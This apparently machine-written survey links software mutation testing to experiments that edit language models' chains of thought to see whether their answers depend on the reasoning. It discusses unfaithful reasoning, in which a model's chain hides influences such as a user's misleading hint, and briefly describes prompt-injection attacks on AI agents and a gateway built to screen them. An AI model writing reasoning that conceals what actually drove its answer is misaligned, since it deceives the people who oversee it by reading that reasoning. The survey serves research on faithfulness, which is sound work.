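# Mutation testing methods applied to checking whether model answers depend on reasoning

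## Two experiments with the same form: editing programs and editing reasoning

Mutation testing measures how good a set of software tests is. An engineer makes many copies of a program, puts one small deliberate error into each, runs the tests on every copy, and counts how many errors they catch. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run an experiment of much the same form. These models often write out some reasoning before they answer a question, and the researchers alter that reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

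Software engineers have used mutation testing since the 1970s and know a good deal about how its scores can mislead. Few papers connect this work to research on model reasoning, so most lessons that carry over between the fields have to come from comparing their procedures.

### How mutation testing works

A test pairs an input to a program with the output the program should give, and a test suite is a collection of tests. A program that passes its whole suite may be correct, or the tests may be too weak to expose its faults.

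Suppose a museum charges 5 dollars for children under 12 and 10 dollars for everyone else. Three lines of Python, a common programming language, work out the price:

```
def price(age):
    if age < 12: return 5
    return 10
```

The suite has two tests, which check that a visitor aged 8 pays 5 dollars and a visitor aged 30 pays 10. The program passes both. An engineer then changes "<" to ">". The altered program charges the 8-year-old 10 dollars, so the first test fails and the suite catches the error. Next, the engineer goes back to the original and changes "<" to "<=", which means "less than or equal to". The 8-year-old still pays 5 dollars and the 30-year-old still pays 10, so both tests pass, although the program now undercharges every 12-year-old. Neither test checks the age at which the price changes. A third test, for a visitor aged 12, would catch this error.

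Each altered program is a mutant. The rule that produced it, here "replace one comparison sign with another", is a mutation operator. Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, give the example of an operator that turns "and" into "or". They also give the standard definition of a kill, in which a test suite kills a mutant if at least one test produces a different result on the mutant than on the original program. Otherwise the mutant survives. These terms have hardly changed since. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) use them in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, with an operator that turns "equals" into "does not equal".

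The count of kills becomes a mutation score. DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, wrote it for a program P and a suite T as

ms(P, T) = |DM(P, T)| / (|M(P)| − |EM(P)|)

Here M(P) is the set of mutants, DM(P, T) is the set of mutants whose results differ from those of P on at least one test in T, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". EM(P) is the set of equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input. No test can kill them, so the formula excludes them from the denominator. The museum's two-test suite kills one of the two mutants and scores 0.5. With the third test it scores 1, which means it catches both of these errors but may miss others.

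DeMillo's intended use was practical: a vendor hands over a program with the tests it has passed, an impartial evaluator scores the tests, and the customer decides whether to accept the software. The score therefore grades the vendor's evidence. Offutt and Untch (2000), in *Mutation 2000*, make the same point from the engineer's side. They say that mutation analysis measures the quality of the tests, and that testing the software is a side effect. In their procedure, a person first checks that the original program gives the right output on each test, and fixes the program if it does not. The mutants run only after this check. The engineer then writes new tests aimed at the surviving mutants and repeats the cycle until the score is high enough.

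Offutt and Untch trace mutation testing to a 1971 term paper by Richard Lipton. In the work usually cited as the origin, *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. They called this the coupling effect, and it is one of the hypotheses that justify using small edits.

### Editing a chain of thought

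A chain of thought, or chain for short, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Take a question simple enough to follow by eye. Ana buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note; how much change does she get? A model might write this chain:

"4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. The answer is 8."

The closing sentence, which states the result outright, is the answer line.

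People want to supervise models by reading their reasoning chains, and *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes this interest as growing. If the answer does not depend on the chain, a supervisor may be checking text that played no part in the decision.

To find out, a researcher can change the first step to "4 × 3 = 13", delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the model writes "20 − 13 = 7. The answer is 7.", its answer has followed the edit. Here 7 is the entailed answer, the one that correct reasoning from the edited chain would give. The model might instead write "20 − 12 = 8" without mentioning the 13, or point out that 4 × 3 is really 12, and answer 8 in both cases. It might also answer 9, which follows from neither version.

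In mutation testing terms, the edited chain is a mutant. It is killed if the answer changes, whether to 7 or 9, and survives if the answer stays 8. Researchers who work on chains rarely use these terms, though some use similar ones. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging chains one at a time, describes a "counterfactual operator" that perturbs a chain, and counts a step as causally important if the perturbation changes the final answer.

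### Four tests from 2023

This method got its usual form from experiments by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), almost all of them at Anthropic, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They do not mention mutation testing, but their experiments resemble it. Their main model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model) and was further trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and had it write 100 chains of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences per chain. After each chain, they used a fixed prompt to request the single most likely answer.

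In the early answering test, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain off after each sentence in turn, starting from an empty chain, and asked for the answer without any further reasoning. For Ana's pens, at one of these cuts the model would see only "4 × 3 = 12." after the question. A different answer from the one given after the full chain counts as dependence on the missing part. If the model already answers 8 from the question alone, the written steps made no difference to the answer. The researchers call such reasoning post-hoc, since the conclusion was settled before the model produced the reasoning.

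Adding mistakes is the test closest to the edit from 12 to 13. A separate model, not trained on human feedback, rewrote one sentence of the chain to include an error. The researchers kept the chain up to that sentence, inserted the faulty version, and had the main model write the rest of the chain before answering. They counted a different final answer as dependence on the chain. They estimated that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth of the edits may have lacked one.

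One example from Lanham and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on the details of scoring. The question stated that 30% of an imaginary population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asked what share of the whole population has at least four. The correct answer, 7.2%, was among the options. The edit changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model correctly calculated 6% from the edited figure, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. Because its answer had changed, the test counted this as a sign of dependence. Lanham and colleagues observe that the model often picks the option nearest to its result, and give this as an example, but 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had chosen the nearest option, its answer would have stayed the same, and the test would have recorded no dependence even though the model had followed the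 edited reasoning just as closely.

For the paraphrasing test, a language model reworded the opening of the chain (the first sentence, then the first two, and so on) without seeing the question. The main model then wrote the remainder and answered. Results are read the opposite way here, because rewording should preserve the content. If accuracy fell, the model must have been relying on the exact wording, perhaps on information encoded in a form that human readers would miss. Steady accuracy suggests it relied on the content. The researchers did not reword whole chains, because the model nearly always states its answer near the end and the reworded chain would still contain it. The later *FaithCoT-Bench* also lists paraphrasing as a test, but describes rewordings that may invert or distort the meaning of a step. After such an edit, a changed answer would suggest dependence on the content.

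The last test replaced the entire chain with filler tokens, which were rows of dots. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a model performs some computation for each token, so a longer chain allows more computation regardless of what it says. The researchers tried rows from zero tokens up to the length of the longest chain collected for that question, and the model wrote only its answer. If dots raised accuracy as real chains do, the benefit of a chain might come mostly from the extra computation rather than the content. Where a real chain helps and dots do not, the answer depends on something in the text.

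The main results for these last two tests, paraphrasing and filler tokens, are also measured differently, as accuracies. Early answering and adding mistakes instead compare the model's new answer with its earlier one, right or wrong, just as mutation testing compares a mutant's output with the original program's. Accuracy is a coarser measure because it can stay the same when some answers become right and others become wrong.

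### What the 2023 experiments found

For early answering and adding mistakes, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the chain came before the cut or the mistake. They used the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 would mean that the answer never changed, and higher scores mean that the answer depends more on the chain.

| Question set | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
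|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions, 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
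| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. The two tests rank the question sets in almost the same order, which is some evidence that they measure the same thing.

However, adding mistakes gives the higher score on every set, and part of that gap may come from chance rather than the mistakes. In that test the model writes the rest of its chain again, with some randomness in word choice, and two chains written independently for the same question sometimes end in different answers even without an edit. Lanham and colleagues plot that chance level in an appendix, next to their paraphrasing results, but the scores in the table aren't adjusted for it.

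The researchers were more surprised by how little dependence had to do with usefulness. On LogiQA the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet that set ranks second for dependence. On HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy by almost five points and still changed a fair share of the answers, so a model can evidently depend on its reasoning without becoming more accurate.

How well the model can do without a chain does seem to matter. When it had to answer directly, it scored 28% on the algebra problems and 96% on the easy science questions, where the chain hardly ever changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues then took models of different sizes and measured how often the answer with a full chain differed from the answer with none. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They also tested sums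 of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, which let them control the difficulty. Larger models changed their answers less often, and each model changed its answers less often on easier sums. Ana's pens would be an easy sum for a large model, which might get to 8 before writing any of the chain.

On six of the eight question sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than both the larger and the smaller models. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from chains of thought on these questions, and Lanham and colleagues suspect that they were unable to use them.

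Paraphrasing left accuracy close to its original level on almost all the question sets, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy on any of them, and on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA accuracy fell slightly as the rows got longer. The researchers concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why chains of reasoning helped.

That was a sound reading of a 2023 model, but the filler result no longer holds. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had newer models answer mathematics questions without a chain, and found that filler such as counting numbers raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which tries to decode what models compute while they read filler, cites a larger effect from the same line of work, in which 300 counting tokens raised the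 accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked steps. Nobody had trained these models to use filler. For recent models, then, higher accuracy with a chain than without one is weaker evidence that the chain's content caused the improvement, so edits that change the content but keep the length have become more important.

### Dependence and faithfulness

Lanham and colleagues present all four tests as measures of faithfulness. They borrow their definition from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg: a faithful chain "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". If editing the chain changes the answer, that directly shows that the answer depends on the chain's content. Faithfulness is a stronger claim because it concerns everything that went into the answer, including anything missing from the chain.

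Suppose the question about the pens ends with the user's remark, "I think she gets 9 dollars back," and the model writes "4 × 3 = 11. 20 − 11 = 9. The answer is 9." If a researcher changes the 11 to 10 and lets the model continue, it may well answer 10, which would show that the answer depends on the chain. The chain is still not faithful, because the model wrote 11 to agree with the user's remark, and that remark appears nowhere in the reasoning.

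Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a misleading cue in the prompt can sway a model's answer while the chain offers a different justification. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) call this biased reasoning. They distinguish it from ignored reasoning, where the answer does not depend on the chain, which truncating the chain or adding mistakes to it can expose. They measured both on the same model, with 300 questions from each of four sets. When the model wrote its chain as a series of smaller questions and answers, added mistakes changed its final answer about three times as often as with an ordinary chain (a score of 28.7 against 9.6). However, misleading cues lowered its accuracy by 16.0 percentage points, against 11.3 for the ordinary chain. The question-and-answer format made answers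 depend more on the reasoning but also left the model more open to influences that the reasoning did not disclose, which edits alone would not have shown.

The two measures can improve together. In a further version, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model answer each smaller question in a separate conversation, where it could not see a cue in the original question. Sensitivity to mistakes rose to 33.6, and the loss from misleading cues shrank to 3.6 points. The loss shrank because the separate conversations hid the cues, which is a different remedy from making the model attend to its own text.

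A chain can also fail the dependence test and still be accurate. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has settled on its conclusion may still describe how it got there. For example, a model might work out 12 and then 8 internally, and afterwards write down those same steps. They concede that they could not know whether a chain matched what went on inside the model, because they had no independent view of it.

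## What plays the part of the program, the test and the mutant

In software, a mutation score measures how well the tests detect faults, because the engineer can trust the computer to run the program as written. With a chain of thought, the roles of program, test and mutant can be assigned in at least two ways. An edit that leaves the answer unchanged may indicate that the answer doesn't depend on the chain, or that the experiment was too weak to detect the dependence. Papers on chains of thought rarely state these roles, so readers mostly have to infer them from the procedures.

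### The chain as the program

The more natural mapping treats the chain as the program, the model as the machine that runs it, the question as the input and the final answer as the output. Ana's program has two lines, "4 × 3 = 12" and "20 − 12 = 8", and changing the 12 to 13 makes a mutant. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a proposal for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, uses similar language in describing earlier work on how far answers shift when steps "are mutated". Its own score is 1 − S(a, a′), where a is the original answer, a′ is the answer after the edit, and S measures how similar the two are in meaning. Under this score a mutant can be partly killed, whereas software engineers count each mutant as either killed or not.

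Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested the comparison with programs directly. They trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters on two tasks, long multiplication and finding the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum. On the larger multiplications, the model failed completely without a chain of thought but was nearly always right with one, even when they stripped the chain down to numbers and symbols. They then replaced one intermediate number in the chain with a random one, and counted a success only if the model gave the answer that followed from the new number. In one case, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8493 by 7, and it wrote 59471, as the altered carry requires, instead of 59451.

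Such edits often succeeded, though less often in multiplication than in the grid task. Shortcuts caused the largest group of failures. In the step 7967 × 1000, a changed carry altered the next digit, but the model still wrote the usual product, apparently because it copies a number multiplied by 1 instead of assembling it from the digits. So a model can run its chain much as a computer runs a program, but it may also fail to use a written value that the procedure requires. The model was small and trained for tasks it could hardly do without the chain, so the result may not apply to large models on easy questions.

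A surviving mutant means something different for a language model than for a program. In the museum program, the change from "<" to "<=" survived because nobody had tested a visitor aged 12. The computer executed the faulty line exactly as written, so the gap was in the tests. A language model can skip a faulty line, correct it, or take its answer straight from the question. If Ana's answer stays at 8 after the edit to 13, it is natural to suspect a weak link between the chain and the answer, even if every step of the original chain was correct.

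The researcher also lacks the engineer's remedy of adding another test when a mutant survives. Ana's chain handles one question, and a new question would call for a new chain, so the researcher cannot try a second input on the same chain.

*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, uses the term "counterfactual mutations" for edits of this kind. It concerns models that call outside tools and must base their answers on the evidence those tools return. The experiment holds the evidence fixed and compares the model's normal chain with an edited chain and with no chain. The outcome is the probability that the evidence supports the final answer, rather than the answer itself. An edit could change the answer's wording and leave it equally well supported, or could even improve the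 support. The motive is practical because developers train models on such chains and build safety monitors that read them.

### The check as the test suite

The other mapping evaluates the test suite, as mutation testing does in software. Here the test suite is the whole checking procedure, such as adding a mistake to the reasoning and comparing answers. The mutants are models, reasoning chains or explanations that researchers know to be unfaithful, and the originals are ones they know to be faithful. A good check tells the two apart, so if an unfaithful case passes as faithful, the check is at fault.

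Explanations known for certain to be faithful or unfaithful are hard to obtain. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) obtains them by editing a model's knowledge to make two versions with conflicting facts, each of which produces an explanation. An explanation that reflects the first version's knowledge is faithful to that version and unfaithful to the second. In some tasks an explanation may fit both versions, and then no check could be expected to distinguish them. Such a pair resembles an equivalent mutant, although the paper does not use the term.

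Chains can also serve as mutants. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests language models that judge reasoning. It takes chains of at least five steps, all marked correct by human labellers, and replaces one step near the middle with a plausible but illogical rewrite, leaving the rest unchanged. This is nearly the edit that Lanham and colleagues made when they added mistakes, but here the altered chain goes to the judge and not to the model that wrote it, so an overlooked error is the judge's failure. The test measures whether judges notice broken logic, which is narrower than faithfulness.

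| | Software | Chain as program | Check as test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers alter | The program | The chain | A model, chain or explanation of known status |
| What runs or examines it | The computer and the tests | The model, on one question | The check |
| A kill | A test gives a different result | The answer changes | The check separates the bad case from the good one |
| A survivor counts against | The tests | The chain's link to the answer | The check |
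| Question answered | Would these tests catch faults? | Does this answer depend on this chain? | Would this check catch unfaithful reasoning? |

The two mappings are complementary. If editing Ana's chain doesn't change the answer, that supports a claim about the chain only if the check would have detected dependence. Evidence that it would have comes from cases where the correct result is known, such as the logic puzzles with known proofs in *Interventional Grounding Audits* or the human-labelled cases in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026).

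### Three explanations for a survivor

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026), a paper from another field, shows how one experiment can leave both kinds of conclusion open. It studies a gateway that protects AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Filters that need little computation settle the clear cases and pass the borderline ones to a classifier, which labels each as malicious or benign. Later rules determine whether that label has any effect. The paper draws an explicit parallel with mutation testing, with the classifier's labels as the thing mutated and a benchmark of prompts as the test suite.

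Engineers usually measure such a stage by switching it off and counting the detections lost. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş call this deletion, and object that it removes the routing of certain inputs to the classifier as well as the classifier's judgement. Someone then has to decide whether the gateway allows those inputs, blocks them or sends them to a fallback, and each choice makes a different experiment. Substitution leaves the classifier running but overwrites its output, so only the content of the judgement changes. Their four mutation operators always answer "malicious", always answer "benign", answer at random with the classifier's own frequency of "malicious", or shuffle its labels among the inputs. The benchmark kills a mutant when a statistical test distinguishes its decisions from the original's, and they record whether the mutant did better or worse.

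When a mutant survives, they consider three explanations. The later rules may almost entirely prevent the label from affecting the outcome. The classifier may do no better than chance on the inputs it receives, so random labels work just as well. Or the benchmark may be too weak to detect a real difference. They accept the last explanation only where the label could have affected the outcome and the classifier did better than chance.

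Their system contains no chain of thought, but the same three explanations apply to an edited one. If changing 12 to 13 leaves Ana's answer at 8, the model may have settled on 8 before reading the step. In another chain, the edited sentence might have been "Let me work through this carefully", which carries no information. Or the question might offer only the options 2, 8 and 20, so a model that correctly continued to 7 would still pick 8 as the nearest. The survivor would then count against the question, much as it would count against a weak test in software. Counting a survivor against the chain is therefore a default that a researcher has to justify by excluding the other explanations.

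The difference between deletion and substitution also carries over. Deleting "4 × 3 = 12" leaves a gap that the model can fill by multiplying again. If the answer stays the same, the model doesn't need the sentence, but it may still have used it when it was there. Changing 12 to 13 is a better test of whether the model used the sentence. Of the tests from 2023, early answering is a deletion and adding mistakes is a substitution, while the rows of dots closely resemble the gateway's fixed label.

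### Objections from machine learning

Software engineers had tried to apply mutation testing to machine learning before anyone edited reasoning chains, by altering trained models or their training data. Panichella and Liem (2021) argued in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* that researchers doing this had often lost track of what they were testing. Their objections concern image classifiers and similar systems, so we can only infer how they apply to reasoning chains.

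Panichella and Liem distinguish production code from the test code that checks it. They compare training a model to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and revise the program until it passes. In this comparison, the training algorithm is the programmer, the model is the program, and the labelled examples are the tests. One proposed mutation operator gives some training examples wrong labels. This changes the tests rather than the program, so it cannot measure how good the tests are. Of the operators then in use, they find that only those applied to an already trained model clearly fit the classical method. They ask researchers to state what the production code and the test code are. *MILE* (2024), which applies mutation testing to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, defines its program, operators and test set separately.

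The same confusion can arise with chains. *Interventional Grounding Audits* replaces a term in one premise of a logic puzzle with an invented symbol, runs the model again, and looks for changes in each step's conclusion. The premises belong to the question, so this edit changes the input, and the model then writes a new program. This can show that the reasoning responds to the premise, but not that the answer depends on the reasoning. When a researcher edits one step and lets the model write the rest, as in the test with added mistakes, only the text up to and including the edit is the mutant. The later steps are part of its output. An answer line left in the chain is a bigger problem, because it puts the expected output inside the program, where the model can copy it.

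Panichella and Liem object that some mutation operators are unrealistic. These operators duplicate a layer of a neural network or change its activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. The software that trains networks would never make such mistakes on its own. They add that the human mistakes that do matter, such as collecting biased data, are often not small and do not show in any single example. Realism matters in software testing because a mutation score is supposed to predict whether tests will catch real faults. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) therefore treats mutants as suitable goals only if they are coupled to real faults, meaning that tests that catch the mutants also tend to catch the faults.

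The objection that planted errors differ from the ones models make matters less for a claim about dependence. A large model would seldom write "4 × 3 = 13" by itself, but if its answer changes to 7 when that line is planted, the answer depended on that number. The oddness of the error matters mainly when the answer stays the same, since the model may have detected and ignored an obvious error but would have followed a subtler one. The objection applies in full when the check plays the part of the test suite, because a check that catches planted cases of unfaithful reasoning may still miss the kinds that models produce unprompted. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* rejects random text as a stand-in for unfaithful explanations, partly because random text is not a meaningful explanation.

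Panichella and Liem also argue that machine learning has no clear idea of a small mutant. Training the same model twice on the same data can produce two noticeably different models, even though nothing has been mutated. Changing one artificial neuron may have a large effect or none, depending on the neuron. Almost the same objection applies to chains. Inserting the single word "not" can reverse a conclusion, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Two unedited chains for the same question can also end in different answers, as Lanham and colleagues saw.

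Panichella and Liem note that a program should pass all its tests before mutation begins, but a trained model is not expected to, since a perfect fit to the training data is a sign of overfitting. This causes less trouble for reasoning chains, because an experiment can test whether an answer depends on the reasoning even if the answer is wrong.

### Why small edits were supposed to be enough

Mutation testing makes only small changes, although real faults can be large. Two hypotheses justify this. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) stated both precisely enough to examine.

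Let P be a program, f the function it is supposed to compute, and Φ the set of programs close to P. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that either P computes f or some program in Φ does. Suppose P gives the right output on every test in a set D, and every program in Φ that behaves differently from P disagrees with it on at least one of those tests. Then P must be correct. If it were not, some program Q in Φ would compute f, and Q would disagree with P on at least one test. But P and Q both give the right output on every test, so they cannot disagree. The tests are only assumed to rule out alternatives to P within Φ, so the argument fails if the correct program lies outside Φ.

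DeMillo and colleagues offered no proof in 1978 when they assumed that programmers are that competent, which is an empirical question. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) recount in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* that one early study classed about 20% of the faults it examined as simple and another about 85%. A much larger survey of over 4,000 open-source projects found that most real faults differed substantially from the correct code. Stein and colleagues tried to recreate 397 real bugs from five Java projects by repeatedly applying mutation operators to the corrected code. They concluded that the hypothesis seems to hold, but that the usual operators cannot reliably reproduce real bugs, mainly because these operators do not add new method calls or blocks of code.

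The counterpart hypothesis for chains would be that a wrong chain is usually a small edit away from a right one. *Masked Thought* (2024) sorts errors using categories from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). A miscalculation or a single missing step needs one repair, but a misunderstood question or an incoherent argument needs substantial rewriting. The hypothesis can hold only for chains with errors of the first two types. A procedure in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) could help to measure how common these chains are. In it, the model replaces the first wrong step with a different one and continues from there.

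Even a good result would not serve the same purpose for chains as the hypothesis does for programs. The rival to a correct program is a slightly different program, whereas the rival to "the model got 8 by following these steps" is "the model got 8 from the question and then wrote these steps", and the text may be identical either way. If the answer follows an edit to 7, that is direct evidence against this rival and requires no assumption about nearby chains. It doesn't show whether something undisclosed, such as the user's remark about 9 dollars, shaped the steps. Closeness matters more when researchers plant unfaithful cases to test a check, because they must assume that real unfaithful reasoning resembles what they planted.

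The coupling effect hypothesis concerns how many of the programs in Φ an engineer has to try. Budd and colleagues pick out a small subset μ, the mutants proper, and ask whether tests that distinguish P from every program in μ also distinguish it from every program in Φ. *The Theory of Composite Faults*, by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, repeats an earlier wording of the hypothesis, that tests that detect all the simple faults in a program will detect a high percentage of the complex ones. Experiments on programs largely support this, but Gopinath and colleagues object that it doesn't define a simple fault unambiguously. In Python, "x, y = y, x" swaps two values. Changing it to "x, y = x, y" alters the text in two places, but they count it as one fault because the two changes cannot be separated in the instructions that the computer runs.

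Ana's chain poses the same problem. Changing 12 to 13 in both lines gives "4 × 3 = 13. 20 − 13 = 7", which makes one change of content in several places. Changing only the first line is a smaller edit to the text, but the result is harder to interpret because the chain contradicts itself and the model could use either 12 or 13.

Applied to chains, the coupling effect would predict that if every single-step edit changes the answer, most combinations of edits will change it too. It does not support the conclusion that a chain as a whole did nothing because no single edit changed the answer, though people who suspect the chain is decorative usually want to argue this. Gopinath and colleagues note that the formal statement of the hypothesis covers only the case where tests detect all the simple faults. If a chain works out the 12 twice by different routes, a model may recover from an error in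 either calculation and still depend on the two together.

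## How an edit reaches the answer, and where it can stop

When a mutant survives, the effect of the edit has stopped somewhere between the changed line and the output. Software engineers divide that route into stages to identify where the effect stopped and what kind of test would carry it further. The same stages help classify what happens after an edit to a chain of thought, although a model can stop an error in ways that a computer cannot.

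### From the changed line to the output

Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, give three conditions that must hold in sequence for a fault in a program to produce a wrong output. The program must execute the faulty code, the execution must leave an error in the program's state (the values it holds in memory at that moment), and the error must propagate to the output. These conditions are commonly shortened to "reach, infect, propagate".

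In the museum mutant that has "<=" in place of "<", every visitor's age reaches the changed comparison. The original and changed comparisons give the same result for the visitors aged 8 and 30, so the state stays correct. Only an age of 12 infects it. If the museum adds a line that multiplies the price by 0 on free-entry days, the mutant still works out the wrong price for a 12-year-old on those days, but the visitor pays nothing either way. Voas and Miller call an error like this cancelled.

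*Constraint-Based Automatic Test Data Generation* (DeMillo and Offutt, 1991) describes tools that write algebraic constraints for a test aimed at a particular type of fault, then solve them. For the museum mutant, the constraint is age = 12, which makes the two comparisons differ. Offutt had already named the three conditions reachability, necessity and sufficiency in 1988, according to *An Information Flow Model of Fault Detection* (Thompson, Richardson and Clarke, 1993).

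Corrupting a program's state is often easier than changing its output. Thompson and her colleagues trace a small program that adds two numbers where it should multiply them. They run five tests, and every one leaves a wrong value in memory. In the first test, a later multiplication wipes out the difference. In the second, the wrong value enters a comparison that would have been false with the right value too. In the third, the program takes the wrong branch, but both branches assign the same values. Only the last two tests give a wrong output. Testers call a correct output from a corrupted state coincidental correctness, and Thompson and her colleagues describe it as very common.

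In *PIE* (propagation, infection and execution), Voas (1992) proposed estimating the probability of each stage separately. Voas and Miller explain how to estimate infection and propagation. For infection, an engineer mutates a line and compares the program's state just after it with the original's. If 345 of 1,000 executions leave a different state, the estimate is 0.345. For propagation, the engineer pauses the program after a line, overwrites one variable with a random value, and resumes the program. If the output changes in 3 of 10 runs, the estimate is 0.3.

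Judging by the procedures, editing a reasoning chain resembles propagation analysis more than it resembles mutating code. Changing the 12 in "4 × 3 = 12" to 13 and letting the model continue is like overwriting a stored value in a program and resuming the run. But the program has only one copy of that value, whereas a model may also have computed the 12 internally and still has the 4 and the 3 from the question, so the wrong number in the chain need not corrupt anything the model uses.

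### Comparing states and comparing outputs

In strong mutation, a test kills a mutant only if the output differs, which is the rule the museum example has used so far. In weak mutation, the program's state only has to differ just after the changed code runs. The test with a 12-year-old visiting on a free day kills the "<=" mutant under weak mutation but not under strong mutation. Offutt and Untch class weak mutation as an approximation that saves computing time. However, it ignores propagation, which the dissertation *Dynamic Impact Analysis* describes as important and says takes a lot of resources to secure.

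For Ana's pens, a weak comparison checks the next step. If the model reads "4 × 3 = 13" and writes "20 − 13 = 7", the edit has infected the chain. A strong comparison checks the final answer, so it can give a different result. If the model writes "20 − 13 = 7. Wait, 4 × 3 is 12, so she gets 8", the edit is killed under the weak comparison but survives under the strong one. The first condition, reaching the changed code, applies differently to language models. A program may never execute a given line, whereas a language model processes every word in its input. But it can still fail to use what it processes, as when the model that Zhu and colleagues trained skipped a carried digit because it had a shortcut.

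Voas and Miller also give a reason to look at intermediate steps. Faults tend to stay hidden in programs that turn many possible inputs into few possible outputs, so Voas and Miller advise designers to make such programs return more of their internal state. Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness, because a single-letter answer shows little of what happened in the reasoning chain.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons, though not under these names. They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers, using 256 chains in one fixed format. For 111 + 435, the chain goes through 511 and 541 to reach 546. In their first experiment, they changed one number in the chain, such as the 511 just before the model adds 30, and read only the next number. Averaged over five steps, the model gave the number that followed from the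 edit 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered number about half the time.

In the second experiment, the researchers let the model continue to the end. Human annotators found that it carried the error to a wrong final answer in 3.3% of 60 chains. When a language model labelled all 3,072 chains, the figure was 11.7%. The strong comparison therefore showed a much smaller effect than the weak one, although the two experiments did not edit exactly the same places. The first figure may be low because an altered 611 stood close to an unaltered 511. When the researchers changed both copies, the model always followed the change.

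### Cutting the chain at the edit

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, traced the effects of edits on a much larger scale. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. They took questions from GSM8K (school math word problems), MMLU (exam questions), and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, difficult reasoning tasks). They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with a chain of at least three steps.

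For each chain they altered one step, about a quarter, a half or three quarters of the way through, then deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On GSM8K the edit changed a number or an arithmetic operator. On the other two sets the edit was text that confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right answer, reversed a conclusion, drew a false analogy or contradicted a premise. This gave 21,238 continuations from 7,691 chains.

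Jia and Mu sort the continuations into three outcomes. Suppose the edited step is "4 × 3 = 13". In silent bypass, the model writes "20 − 12 = 8" without comment. In self-correction, it first remarks that 4 × 3 is 12. In error propagation, it ends with a wrong answer such as 7. The edit counts as killed if the error propagates and as surviving in the other two cases.

| Question set | Accuracy with chain, Gemma (%) | Silent bypass, Gemma (%) | Self-correction, Gemma (%) | Propagation, Gemma (%) | Propagation, Llama (%) | Propagation, DeepSeek (%) |
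|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| BBH | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

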